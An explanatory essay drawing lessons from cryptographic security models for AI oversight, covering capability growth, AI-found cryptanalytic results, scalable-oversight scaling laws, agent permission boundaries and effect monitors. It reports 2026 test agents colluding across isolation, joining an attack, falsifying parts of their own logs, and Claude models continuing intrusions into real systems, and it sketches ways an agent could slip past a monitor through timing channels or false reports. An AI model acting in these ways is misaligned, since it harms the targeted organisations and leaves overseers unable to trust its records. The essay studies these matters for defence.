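If the computing power available to attackers doubled every four months, defenders would have to add three bits to their keys each year, because each doubling cancels one bit. Moving from a 128-bit key to a 256-bit key would offset 128 doublings, or about 43 years of growth. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a very widely used cipher, scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key, so encryption with the longer key takes only about 40% more work.

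A mathematical shortcut could cancel many of these bits at once, so cryptographers also attack versions of a cipher with fewer rounds to see how much margin the full version has. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had found an improved attack on a reduced-round version of AES. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) notes that the attack didn't affect any system in use.

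AI capability has been growing at roughly the pace in the example, at least as measured by METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In January 2026, METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months. At METR's rate, 128 doublings would take 31 years.

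Nobody knows how to convert the length of the tasks a model can complete into a chance of defeating a safeguard. Doubling this time horizon doesn't double the number of keys the model can test. It might make no difference to a particular safeguard, or it might let the model find a trick that makes the safeguard useless.

The trend is more useful for estimating how fast tests go out of date. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a model that can complete two-hour tasks will have a successor a year later that can complete 16-hour tasks. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours, and two of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were already well past that. A defender can lengthen a cryptographic key by changing a setting, but to measure longer horizons METR needs new tasks that would take a skilled person days or weeks, and a way to tell whether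 a model has completed them honestly.

### When quantum computers joined the adversary class

Cryptographers have already had to cope with one large change in what attackers might be able to do. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm for quantum computers, which use quantum effects to do certain calculations much faster than ordinary computers can. The algorithm factors large numbers in polynomial time, which breaks RSA encryption. It also computes discrete logarithms, recovering the secret power *x* from gˣ, which breaks ElGamal.

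Researchers had already made some progress on solving discrete logarithms with ordinary computers. According to *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026), the best known methods for finite fields, the number systems that early schemes used, take subexponential time, which grows more slowly than any exponential in the key length. Nobody knew a comparable general method for elliptic curves, a newer setting that allows much shorter keys, but Shor's algorithm works against both.

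Once the class of efficient attackers includes quantum computers, the Diffie–Hellman assumption is false, so ElGamal's security proof no longer shows that it is secure, even though the reduction and the definition of the security game are still correct. Shannon's perfect secrecy is unaffected because it never limited the attacker's computation. AES also remains secure. Grover's algorithm, the best known quantum method of searching for a key, takes a number of steps roughly equal to the square root of the number of keys, so it would need about 2⁶⁴ steps for a 128-bit key and 2¹²⁸ for a 256-bit key.

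Public-key systems needed new mathematics instead of longer keys. The leading replacements use lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) describes their main drawback, the extra data they send. Setting up a shared key takes 2,272 bytes with one lattice scheme and 64 with a modern elliptic-curve scheme. The paper reports that over 35% of the non-automated encrypted web traffic handled by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used post-quantum encryption in 2025. Cloudflare was only then beginning a major push to replace the signatures that prove a website's identity.

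Official migration plans run for about another decade. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to finish initial planning by 2028, move their high-priority systems by 2031 and complete the change by 2035, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. US federal agencies must change how their most important systems establish keys by the end of 2030 and how they sign data by the end of 2031, and must move their remaining systems by 2035. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* says one reason for the slow pace is that applications and devices often come with their own cryptography, so organisations have to update each implementation separately. In the meantime, thieves can store encrypted data and wait for a machine that can decrypt it.

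If the plans hold, the migration to post-quantum cryptography will end in 2035, 41 years after Shor published his algorithm. Cryptographers had this long because they knew the attack decades before anyone could build a machine large enough to run it. AI developers have no comparable description of what their next model will be able to do, and they release new models within months. A quantity that doubles every four months would double about 27 more times by the end of 2035.

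### AI systems that attack hardness assumptions

AI progress threatens the assumption that the underlying problem is hard, not the security proofs themselves. Experts' past failures to solve such a problem are a little like an evaluation, because their value as evidence depends on the ability of whoever tried. In late 2026, AI systems began to produce results that tested the hardness assumption.

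The best-known result concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. Given *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true", each involving at most three variables, the task is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which holds that for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm can solve every case in 2^(ε*n*) steps. Under ETH, better algorithms could bring the exponent below *n*, but it would still grow in proportion to *n*.

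OpenAI and Anthropic each announced on 26 October 2026 that their models had refuted the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both algorithms as:

2^O(*n* · log log *n* / √log *n*)

The O hides a constant factor. The fraction that multiplies *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, which is enough to refute ETH, but it shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the constant left out, the fraction is 1 when *n* is 2¹⁶ and still ½ when *n* is 2²⁵⁶, which is not far below estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

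The algorithm's constants also make it impractical. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimates that even with his improvements, the algorithm would overtake the best existing ones only for problems with about 2^(8.6 billion) variables. He also argues that no algorithm built on the same grid-like plan could overtake them below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. The paper is a single-author preprint written with Anthropic's models, but the first figure could be wrong by an enormous factor and the algorithm would still be unusable.

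Researchers describe the status of the two refutations differently. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that Lean, a program for checking formal proofs, verified a slightly weaker version of OpenAI's bound that still refutes ETH. Such a check makes a mistake in the argument unlikely, though people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years. In November, Brunner and colleagues treated ETH as false, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) described the two preprints only as claiming to refute it.

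If the refutations hold, much of the theory built on ETH needs only modest repairs. Brunner and colleagues return to an older, weaker conjecture from 1990, the satisfiability hypothesis. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^(1 − ε)) steps for any constant ε above zero. The new algorithms don't come close to refuting it, because their exponent grows more slowly than *n* but faster than *n*^0.99 or any other fixed power below 1. Many results that ruled out fast algorithms under ETH still hold with a slightly smaller exponent. The paper also lists conjectures to fall back on if this one fails too.

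The practical consequences for encryption are smaller still. The new algorithms are far from polynomial, so they leave open whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quick to solve. An attacker can write the search for a cipher key as a 3-SAT problem, but the formula needs many more variables than the key has bits. ETH also concerns the hardest formulas of each size, not typical keys. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, which relays reporting by WIRED, notes that the result doesn't directly break existing encryption.

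One follow-up claim is more relevant to systems in use because it concerns the problem on which elliptic-curve encryption and signatures depend. *A Subexponential Time Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithm*, a preprint by Akshima, Bacho and others dated 28 October, claims to solve this problem in subexponential time. Before the preprint, the best general attack using ordinary computers took about as many steps as the square root of the number of points on the curve, or about 2¹²⁸ for a typical 256-bit curve. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) describe the new result as conditional on the two ETH refutations, which they call "still under review".

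A correct proof would mean that the number of steps the attack needs grows more slowly with key length than cryptographers had thought. This wouldn't by itself make elliptic curves unusable. RSA and finite-field systems have faced subexponential attacks for decades, and their users compensate with longer keys, typically about 3,000 bits where an elliptic curve needs 256. The new attack would threaten today's curves only if it needed far fewer than 2¹²⁸ steps at their size. If its speed comes from the 3-SAT algorithms, it probably helps only at key sizes nobody will ever use. The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026) reports that analysts at the brokerage K33 concluded in late November that recent mathematical breakthroughs had not compromised Bitcoin's cryptography. Governments plan to replace elliptic curves anyway because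 of Shor's algorithm.

AI systems have also found a weakness in the mathematics behind the replacements. On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, discovered by an unreleased Claude model. Structured lattices have extra algebraic regularity that makes schemes faster, and two US standards use them, ML-KEM for establishing keys and ML-DSA for signatures. On some of the underlying problems, the attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is only a little slower than polynomial. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations wouldn't come close to breaking the smallest standard versions, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*.

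A lattice scheme of this kind is made of blocks, and the attack's effect depends on whether designers increase the size of the blocks or the number of them. If they made the blocks larger, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than they had believed, so block size would be a poor security parameter. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead keep the block size at 256 and add more blocks. The review group expects others to refine the attack soon, and nobody knows whether refinements could make it practical. Slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices also exist for ordinary computers, and these build on OpenAI's refutation of ETH.

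Anthropic still considers both standards among the strongest available, but The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the findings lowered the company's long-term confidence in structured lattices. Anthropic's other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. The title quotes the head of a cryptocurrency infrastructure firm, who thought the release had scared people for no reason. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told the Wall Street Journal that he worried it was "a harbinger of things to come". Hindustan Times republished the story as *AI Cryptography Breakthroughs Spark Fears of a Bitcoin Doomsday*. Both could be right, since the attack is useless against real systems, but a model found it, which is a reason to expect other attacks.

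The review group advises organisations to continue the migration, because quantum computers could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors*, the group also recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that one discovery doesn't defeat both, and building systems in which engineers can quickly replace a broken scheme. Developers can follow the same advice for the cryptography around an AI system, but they can't as easily replace a faulty assumption about a model's goals, since that may require retraining the model.

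### Overseers that have to keep up

A longer key can't make up for a growing gap between a model and the people or programs that check it. But the checkers can improve too, and if they do, the model's lead over them is what matters. Engels and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight depends on this gap in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*.

They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it, and rated both sides with Elo scores, the system chess players use. In the standard Elo formula, a player who is *D* points weaker than the opponent has an expected score of:

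1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

A player 400 points weaker should therefore win about one game in 11. General ability doesn't translate directly into skill at oversight, so the researchers gave each side a separate score for each game. In their model, this score stays flat while a system is too weak to play properly, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once the system has mastered the game. They checked the approach on a version of Nim, a simple mathematical game, before applying it to four games that resemble oversight.

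They also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The table gives the estimated success rates when the initial overseer is 400 general Elo points weaker than the final system.

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (a game of hidden identities) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code (finding planted flaws in programs) | 10.0% |
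| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. Debate did much better than the others, so a well-chosen procedure can make up for part of the gap, but even in debate the overseer failed almost half the time. The games are simple and the ratings come from current models, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a real developer would fare against a much more capable system. They are more useful for comparing ways of organising oversight.

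Intermediate overseers help only if the game favours the overseer. Suppose catching a violation is easier than hiding one, which gives the overseer a 400-point advantage. A single step across a 400-point gap then succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With ten steps of 40 points, each succeeds 89% of the time, but all ten succeed only 31% of the time. Without any advantage, splitting the gap into two steps lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

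Small risks of oversight failure compound over model generations. If oversight of each new generation has an independent 95% chance of succeeding, the chance that it succeeds for ten generations in a row is about 60%. A failure could also be hard to notice, because the model that got past its overseer would then oversee the next one.

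## Oracle access and the open-ended actions of agents

A cryptographic security game fixes in advance what the attacker can do, however clever the attacker is, just as a chess program has to choose from the same legal moves however strong it gets. An agent that browses the web, runs programs and writes to people has no such fixed set of moves.

### Every move on a list

The attacker in the IND-CPA game can ask for encryptions, submit a pair of messages and make a guess. The chosen-ciphertext game adds the decryption oracle, which lets the attacker break ElGamal. A weaker version of the game allows decryptions only before the attacker receives the ciphertext it has to identify. Cryptographers call this a lunchtime attack because they imagine the attacker using a colleague's computer while the colleague is at lunch.

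The proof depends on the list being complete, because a reduction runs the attacker as part of a larger program that has to answer every request the attacker makes. In Shoup's proof for ElGamal, that program, called D, only has to supply a public key and one ciphertext. D couldn't answer requests for decryptions because it doesn't have the secret power, so the proof doesn't cover attackers that can make such requests. It also doesn't cover any other move that the cryptographer left off the list.

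### Timing as an unlisted move

In these security games, the attacker sends a query and gets an answer, and the definition doesn't include how long the answer took. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) showed that an attacker who measures this time can recover an entire secret key.

One of his targets is a computer that raises many different known numbers *y* to the same secret power *x*. A simple program for this goes through the bits of *x* one at a time. For each bit, the program multiplies a running result by *y* if the bit is 1, or skips the multiplication if the bit is 0, and then squares the result. The time each multiplication takes varies slightly with the numbers involved.

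Suppose the attacker already knows the first few bits. For each *y*, the attacker can calculate the running result so far and estimate how long the next multiplication would take. If the next bit is 1, the total time will tend to be longer for the values of *y* that make this multiplication slow. If the bit is 0, the computer skips the multiplication, so this pattern doesn't appear. The attacker therefore learns the bit and can repeat the procedure for the next one.

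Kocher tested the method on a 120-megahertz Pentium with a 256-bit secret exponent. With 250 timings per comparison, the correct guess fitted the measurements better than a wrong one 88% of the time. Mistakes are easy to notice because the attacker's predictions stop matching the timings after a wrong bit. Apart from work wasted on wrong guesses, the attacker needs only about four times as much computation as the victim. The attacker never has to solve the Diffie–Hellman problem, so the problem is still as hard as ever and any proof that relies on its hardness is still correct.

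Kocher warns that it is difficult to prevent timing attacks by making every operation take the same time, because compilers and memory caches introduce variations that the programmer didn't plan. If the computer holds back each answer until a set time, a change in its power consumption may still reveal when it finished the work.

Random delays give limited protection against timing attacks, because the number of timings the attacker needs grows only with the square of the noise. In Kocher's example, an attacker can recover a system's key from 1,000 timings when their standard deviation is 10 milliseconds. Adding random delays with a standard deviation of one second raises the number of timings needed to about 10 million. This 10,000-fold increase is about what 13 extra bits would add to a key search, and the delays slow every honest user by several seconds.

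Kocher preferred blinding, in which the computer multiplies *y* by a secret random number before the calculation and corrects the result afterwards. The attacker then doesn't know which numbers the computer is working with and can't predict the times. But Kocher noted that blinding doesn't provably prevent timing attacks, since someone could design a malicious routine that signals the secret bits through its running time. Blinding is a defense against accidental leaks, so it may not stop a misaligned model that leaks on purpose.

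### Adding the leak to the model

Timing is one of many side channels through which a device unintentionally leaks information. Others include power consumption and electromagnetic radiation. If cryptographers added each channel to their models only after someone exploited it, the models would always miss the next one. *A Survey of Leakage-Resilient Cryptography* (Kalai and Reyzin, 2019) reviews about 15 years of work on a more general fix, which has produced schemes proven secure against some side-channel attacks.

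*Survey*, by Alwen, Dodis and Wichs, describes a model that allows an attacker to learn information about the secret key, as long as the total stays below a bound ℓ. The attacker can do this repeatedly, choosing what to learn next based on earlier answers. The model doesn't specify whether the information comes from timing, power consumption or a source nobody has discovered yet.

A bound of this kind is useful because an attacker without the leak could guess the ℓ leaked bits and be right with probability at least 2^(−ℓ). The leak therefore makes the attacker at most 2^ℓ times as likely to find the whole key. If a device leaks 100 bits about a random 256-bit key, the chance of guessing the key in one try is still at most 2⁻¹⁵⁶.

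An attacker can sometimes learn part of a message from only part of the key. In the simplest scheme with perfect secrecy, each key bit masks one message bit, so learning a key bit reveals a message bit. Preventing this requires a scheme that spreads the key's protection more evenly. *Leakage-Resilient Cryptography from Minimal Assumptions* (Hazay, López-Alt and colleagues, 2014) shows how to build one from any standard public-key encryption scheme, for any polynomial bound ℓ on the leakage.

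A device that leaks a little information with every use will eventually exceed any fixed limit on total leakage. Brakerski, Kalai and colleagues address this in *Overcoming the Hole in the Bucket* by updating the secret key over time, so the attacker can't keep accumulating information about a single key.

Engineers still have to measure whether the real device stays within the bound. The model also has to restrict what kind of information leaks. If an attacker can choose any efficient calculation on a program's entire internal state and learn one bit of the result, some programs cannot be run securely.

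Leakage bounds limit how much an attacker learns, but they transfer poorly to AI agents, which can do harm by acting. A single bit is enough to approve a payment or open a valve, so limiting the number of bits an agent sends doesn't limit the effects of those bits.

### Chess on paper and chess in a room

Yudkowsky calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, if people can't search it thoroughly enough to find all the best strategies and can't easily prove, from what they know of its rules, that some outcome is unreachable.

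Chess as a formal game has the first property but largely lacks the second. Nobody can search all its positions, but its rules set some absolute limits on what a player can do. A player with only a king and a bishop can't checkmate a lone king, however intelligent that player is. Like Shannon's perfect secrecy, this limit holds against any opponent.

In a game of chess between two people in a room, by contrast, one player could make a move chosen to confuse this particular opponent, bribe the opponent with sweets, switch the pieces while the opponent looks away, or tamper with the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. Any of these could decide who wins the prize, and the limit on a king and bishop does not prevent them. Yudkowsky ranks even real-world noughts and crosses as a richer domain than the formal game of Go.

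An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people can't foresee all the strategies it might use. This is usually because it is smarter than they are. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Anyone who could predict its every move could play at least as well by making those moves. A less capable system can also surprise people if it searches where they wouldn't look. An evolutionary search program that was meant to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, produced a circuit that worked as a radio and picked up a signal from nearby.

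Arbital reserves the term "strong" for cases in which people wouldn't recognise a winning strategy even if they saw it in advance. Someone from the 11th century could understand cooling a house with river water, but wouldn't recognise a drawing of an air conditioner as a way to cool one, because they wouldn't know the physics behind it. This is a problem for any plan in which a person approves each of an agent's actions. The person can refuse everything they don't understand, but then loses the agent's good ideas that people can't follow.

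Cryptographic proofs work well against an opponent like Deep Blue, which chooses only among listed moves, because they cover every such choice. They are weak against actions that aren't listed, such as reading a clock or bribing the referee.

Yudkowsky's working rule is to assume at least a one in three chance that a superintelligence is uncontainable in this sense if it can do anything more complicated than report what is provable in a formal system. This figure is his judgement, and nobody has a way to test it. It is easier to determine whether today's agents have a complete list of moves, because the answer doesn't depend on how intelligent they are.

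### Why nobody can list an agent's moves

A language model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary, so a developer could list every token it can emit in one step. But that list would be like a list of the keys on a keyboard, and wouldn't show what will happen when the text reaches a browser, a computer or a person.

A browser lets an agent use the functions of every website it can reach. The agent might place an order on one site and publish a comment on another, and the owners of both sites can add new functions without telling the agent's developer.

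A shell, which runs typed commands, also lets the agent write new programs. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) explains why no inspection method can always tell, before a program runs, whether it will do something forbidden. For any computation, someone could write a program that first carries it out and then does something forbidden. The program reaches the forbidden step only if the computation finishes. An inspection method that was always right could therefore determine whether any given computation finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A method can still be safe if it rejects every program it can't clear, but it will also reject some harmless ones.

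An agent's reach extends furthest when it can contact people. An agent that can email an office manager can potentially bring about anything the manager can do, including things that involve no computer. To specify everything the agent could do, the developer would have to list every request it might make and every way people might respond.

### Limits from physics and permissions

Physical limits constrain an agent even when nobody can list all its possible actions. However intelligent it is, it can't turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry, send a signal faster than light or search 2¹²⁸ keys. Someone confident in the underlying physics can rely on these limits without guessing at the agent's plans. But the limits still leave plenty of room for harm, including fraud and burglary.

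Permissions constrain an agent much more tightly. A developer can list what the agent may do and block everything else, so an action nobody anticipated fails by default. If an agent can only read one folder and write one file, most of the clever strategies it finds will fail. This works well for agents with narrow jobs.

The barrier that permissions place around an agent gets weaker as the agent's job grows. "May send email" is one line in a list of permissions, but it covers every consequence an email can have. The barrier must also exist in the real system, not only in the developer's description of it. Two disclosures from the summer of 2026 concern barriers that developers believed were in place.

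### Two boundaries that failed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large set of cybersecurity tests in which each agent was supposed to work in isolation from the others. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

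The assumed boundary was between one agent and the next, and the agents crossed it. METR found that they reached milestones together that none could have reached alone, so a developer who had assessed what a single agent could do would have underestimated them. METR also found that some agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and always on a small scale. An overseer who treats such a record as complete and accurate is assuming another boundary, between the agent and its log.

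The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small fraction of the activity. The percentage of falsified transcripts is therefore less certain than the finding that the agents under investigation communicated on a large scale.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The test environment was assumed to have no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the tests. The earliest incidents dated from April, and nobody noticed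 until late July. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had detected the intrusion.

Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had instructed the models to break into a fictional target and told them they had no internet access, so they mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. However, it was assessing its own models, and the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.7 fits its view less well. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and carried on anyway, in two cases after reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

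The incidents are evidence that a developer's account of an agent's interface can be wrong for months without anyone noticing. A security proof that assumed no internet access would have been valid throughout, but it would not have protected the three organisations, because the assumption was false. Neither case shows that agents can get past any barrier. Anthropic's models used an existing gap, and a working barrier might well have stopped them.

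### The AIOracle game

Cryptographers and computer scientists have tried to restore a defined interface to AI systems. Villa and colleagues propose a game that lists the attacker's possible permissions and applies to what they call an AIOracle, which has two phases. LEARN turns data into a model, in one or more rounds. INFER takes a prompt, some context and the model, and returns a result. The definition covers chatbots, image classifiers and agents.

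An AI system sometimes gives bad results when nobody is attacking it, so the game needs a baseline. Villa and colleagues call a system *p*-complete if its result is acceptable with probability at least *p* for any efficient method of choosing prompts that has no access to the model. The attacker's advantage is then:

advantage = Pr[attacker gets an unacceptable result] − (1 − *p*)

If a system produces an unacceptable result 2% of the time without an attacker, and an attacker can raise that to 30%, the advantage is 0.28.

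This definition makes sense for an outside attacker, the kind it is meant for, but it gives strange results for a misaligned model. Suppose a model deliberately gives harmful results 30% of the time with no outsider involved. Its *p* is then 0.7, and an outsider who also gets harmful results 30% of the time has an advantage of zero. The game therefore treats the harm as poor ordinary performance and not as an attack.

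Their main theorem concerns a design in which a "creative" AIOracle proposes a result and a "boring" one accepts or rejects it. If the creative oracle is complete and secure for one requirement, such as helpfulness, and the boring oracle for another, such as harmlessness, then the combination is complete and secure for both. Designers could therefore work on the requirements separately, as cryptographers do when they build a large protocol from smaller ones. But the theorem assumes that both oracles are already secure and doesn't show how to build such an oracle. Villa and colleagues also accept that the boring oracle may need to be about as complex as the creative one.

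They also argue that one strict definition of privacy would make a model useless. Under this definition, an attacker supplies all but one item of the training data and two candidates for the last item, then tries to tell from the finished model which candidate the developer used. The model is private if no attacker can do noticeably better than guessing, which means no single item can have a noticeable effect on the model. One could then replace the whole training set, one item at a time, with little visible effect. A classifier trained on pictures of cats and dogs would therefore have learned almost nothing about either. Practical privacy methods avoid this by allowing each item a small effect, which adds up over many items.

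For an agent, the AIOracle's result is a program that another system then runs. The game ends when INFER returns the program, so the program's effects in a browser, a shell or someone's inbox count only through the test of whether the result was acceptable, and no program can compute that test. Villa and colleagues list every move the attacker can make, but they leave the open-ended part of the problem to the rule that decides who has won.

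They also review practical systems that restrict what agents can do, and these have gaps of their own. Progent limits an agent to the tool calls a task requires, but doesn't deal with harmful text. Conseca generates a policy for each task and checks every proposed action against it. Because it checks actions one at a time, a hijacked agent could look for a series of steps that each pass the check but together do harm, much as Taylor's share-trading AI could write a program through harmless-looking trades.

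### Contracts over an agent's effects

David and colleagues restrict the agent's actions instead of its words. An alignment contract is a precise set of rules about effects, which are events such as a network request, a file access or the start of a program. A monitor checks each effect before it happens and either allows or denies it.

Their running example is an agent that a security firm hires out to look for weaknesses in a client's websites. The monitor allows an effect only if it passes all five checks in the table.

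| Check | Rule in the example | Something it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Only the client's own sites | Following a link to a similarly named site |
| Allowed effects | Only web requests that fetch information | Submitting a login form |
| Forbidden effects | No local files or programs | Opening a file on the agent's computer |
| Budget | At most 10,000 requests in total | Request number 10,001 |
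| Disclosure | Findings go only to the operator's dashboard | Sending findings to another site |

Suppose a page on the client's site contains hidden text that instructs the agent to send its findings to a stranger's server, and the agent obeys. The monitor denies the request because the server is out of scope, regardless of whether the agent was fooled, faulty or malicious.

The central theorem is that the sequence of effects the monitor allows always satisfies the contract, whatever the agent proposes. The proof goes one effect at a time. The record of allowed effects starts empty, so nothing in it violates the contract. If the monitor denies the next effect, the record doesn't change. If it allows the effect, the effect has passed all five checks given everything before it. David and colleagues checked the proof with Lean. The proof is simple, but it doesn't assume that any problem is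 computationally hard or that the agent's intelligence or computing power is limited.

An engineer can also merge two contracts, such as a company's and a client's, if both count costs and disclosures in the same way. The merged contract keeps only the permissions the two share, all the prohibitions of both, and the smaller of each budget, so any record that satisfies it also satisfies both originals.

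The theorem depends on David and colleagues' Effect Observability Assumption, which requires every relevant effect to reach the monitor, correctly described, before it takes place. Meeting this condition takes care even in the website example, because web traffic is normally encrypted. A monitor deep in the operating system can detect where a request is going but not whether it fetches a page or submits a form, so engineers have to place the monitor where it can read the request before encryption. They must also trust the monitor's code and confine any new tools the agent acquires, because the theorem does not apply if a tool bypasses the monitor.

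In Anthropic's tests, a contract limited to the test machines would have protected the three organisations only if a monitor had intercepted every request. Anthropic had believed that there was no path to the internet, so it could also have been wrong about where a monitor was needed.

David and colleagues describe an outside attacker who controls the site under test and tries to hijack the agent. Their proof treats the agent as untrusted, so it also covers an agent that only pretends to be aligned. This makes it one of the few security theorems in which the AI system itself can be the adversary. But a hostile agent could more easily violate the proof's assumptions than an outsider could. An outsider who serves web pages has little contact with the monitor, whereas an agent may run on the same computers, know the contract in detail and have helped to write the monitoring code.

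An agent can also do harm with effects that the contract allows. The monitor in the example receives a request's destination, type and size, but not its content, so it can't distinguish two requests that match in these respects, even if one carries stolen data to an accomplice. The contract also has no rule about the intervals between requests, so an agent could send a message by varying them, using the kind of channel that Kocher exploited. Engineers could close some of these gaps by inspecting content or releasing requests at regular intervals, but this would make the monitor larger and the agent slower. The operator's dashboard is harder to deal with because the agent must be able to report its findings there. A false report in the permitted format passes all five checks, and the contract doesn't cover what the operator does after reading it.

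## Kinds of misbehaving party in secure computation

David and colleagues' monitor allows for an agent that might do anything. Cryptographers often assume that an untrusted party will misbehave only in limited ways, because protecting against every possible behaviour takes more resources. They have worked out these assumptions most carefully in secure computation, where several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their private inputs.

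Suppose three colleagues want to know their total salary. Each splits their own salary into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each colleague. Each then adds up the three numbers they hold and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total salary. (The arithmetic wraps around at some large value, as hours do on a clock, so that a single number reveals nothing.)

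Cryptographers compare a protocol for privately adding up colleagues' salaries with an ideal in which a trusted outsider collects the salaries and announces only the total. The protocol is secure if a dishonest colleague can't achieve anything that they couldn't also achieve with the outsider. A colleague could lie to the outsider about their own salary, so a secure protocol doesn't have to prevent that lie.

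### Semi-honest and malicious parties

A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. In the salary example, a semi-honest colleague learns only the total and whatever follows from it. Aumann and Lindell (2010) point out in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* that security against semi-honest parties is a weak guarantee, suitable mainly for parties who essentially trust each other and worry about accidental leaks.

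An AI model behaves somewhat like a semi-honest party if it does its assigned work but draws conclusions nobody asked for, such as working out from the emails it summarises that its developer plans to replace it. But a semi-honest party follows every step of a program that a cryptographer wrote, while a model's instructions leave most of the steps open. The model also reads the emails in full, so no protocol is hiding anything from it.

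A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way. For example, a colleague could announce a false sum, which gives the others a wrong total while the cheat privately calculates the right one. Protocols with malicious security prevent this, usually by making each party show that it followed the steps. If most parties may be corrupt, though, a cheat can still learn the result and quit before the others learn it.

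Malicious security would appeal to developers who don't know a model's goals, since its guarantee holds whatever those goals are. However, the guarantee covers only what a party can do by sending messages to honest participants, and an agent usually has other ways to act. It also lets the party choose its own input, so it doesn't stop a model from submitting a false report, and neither does David and colleagues' monitor.

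### Semi-malicious parties and AgentCrypt

A semi-malicious party follows the protocol but chooses its "random" numbers however it likes. Suppose a protocol requires an auditor to pick one of 100 files at random and inspect it. A semi-malicious auditor picks a file they know is clean, then inspects it properly. Nobody can prove cheating from that one choice, because an honest auditor might have picked the same file. A protocol with semi-malicious security protects the other parties whatever numbers the semi-malicious party chooses.

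Language models also use random numbers, to pick each token from the probabilities they calculate. *AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses this to fit a model into the semi-malicious class. It treats the model as a fixed program that takes random bits as an extra input, and lets the attacker choose those bits. If the model would reveal a secret once in a billion attempts, the attacker picks the bits that make it do so. A proof therefore has to cover even failures that rare.

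Their system, built at J.P. Morgan, wraps the model in ordinary, deterministic software that the attacker can't influence. In the simpler mode, every cell of a database has a policy that determines who may read it, and the retrieval tool encrypts the cell for those people before the model receives it. In one example, an agent should send Aron's salary to his manager, Alice, but confuses him with Aaron. Alice receives Aaron's encrypted salary but can't read it, because only Aaron's manager has the key.

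In a more powerful mode, the model reads the data itself and calculates with it. The wrapper records which cells the model has read and encrypts the answer so that only someone with permission to read all of them can decrypt it. Suppose Alice is allowed to see her own salary and Bob's but not Charlie's. She asks the model to return her own salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000, and Bob's otherwise. She is allowed to see either number, but which one she gets would tell her something about Charlie's salary. The model has to read Charlie's salary to answer, so Alice can't decrypt the result.

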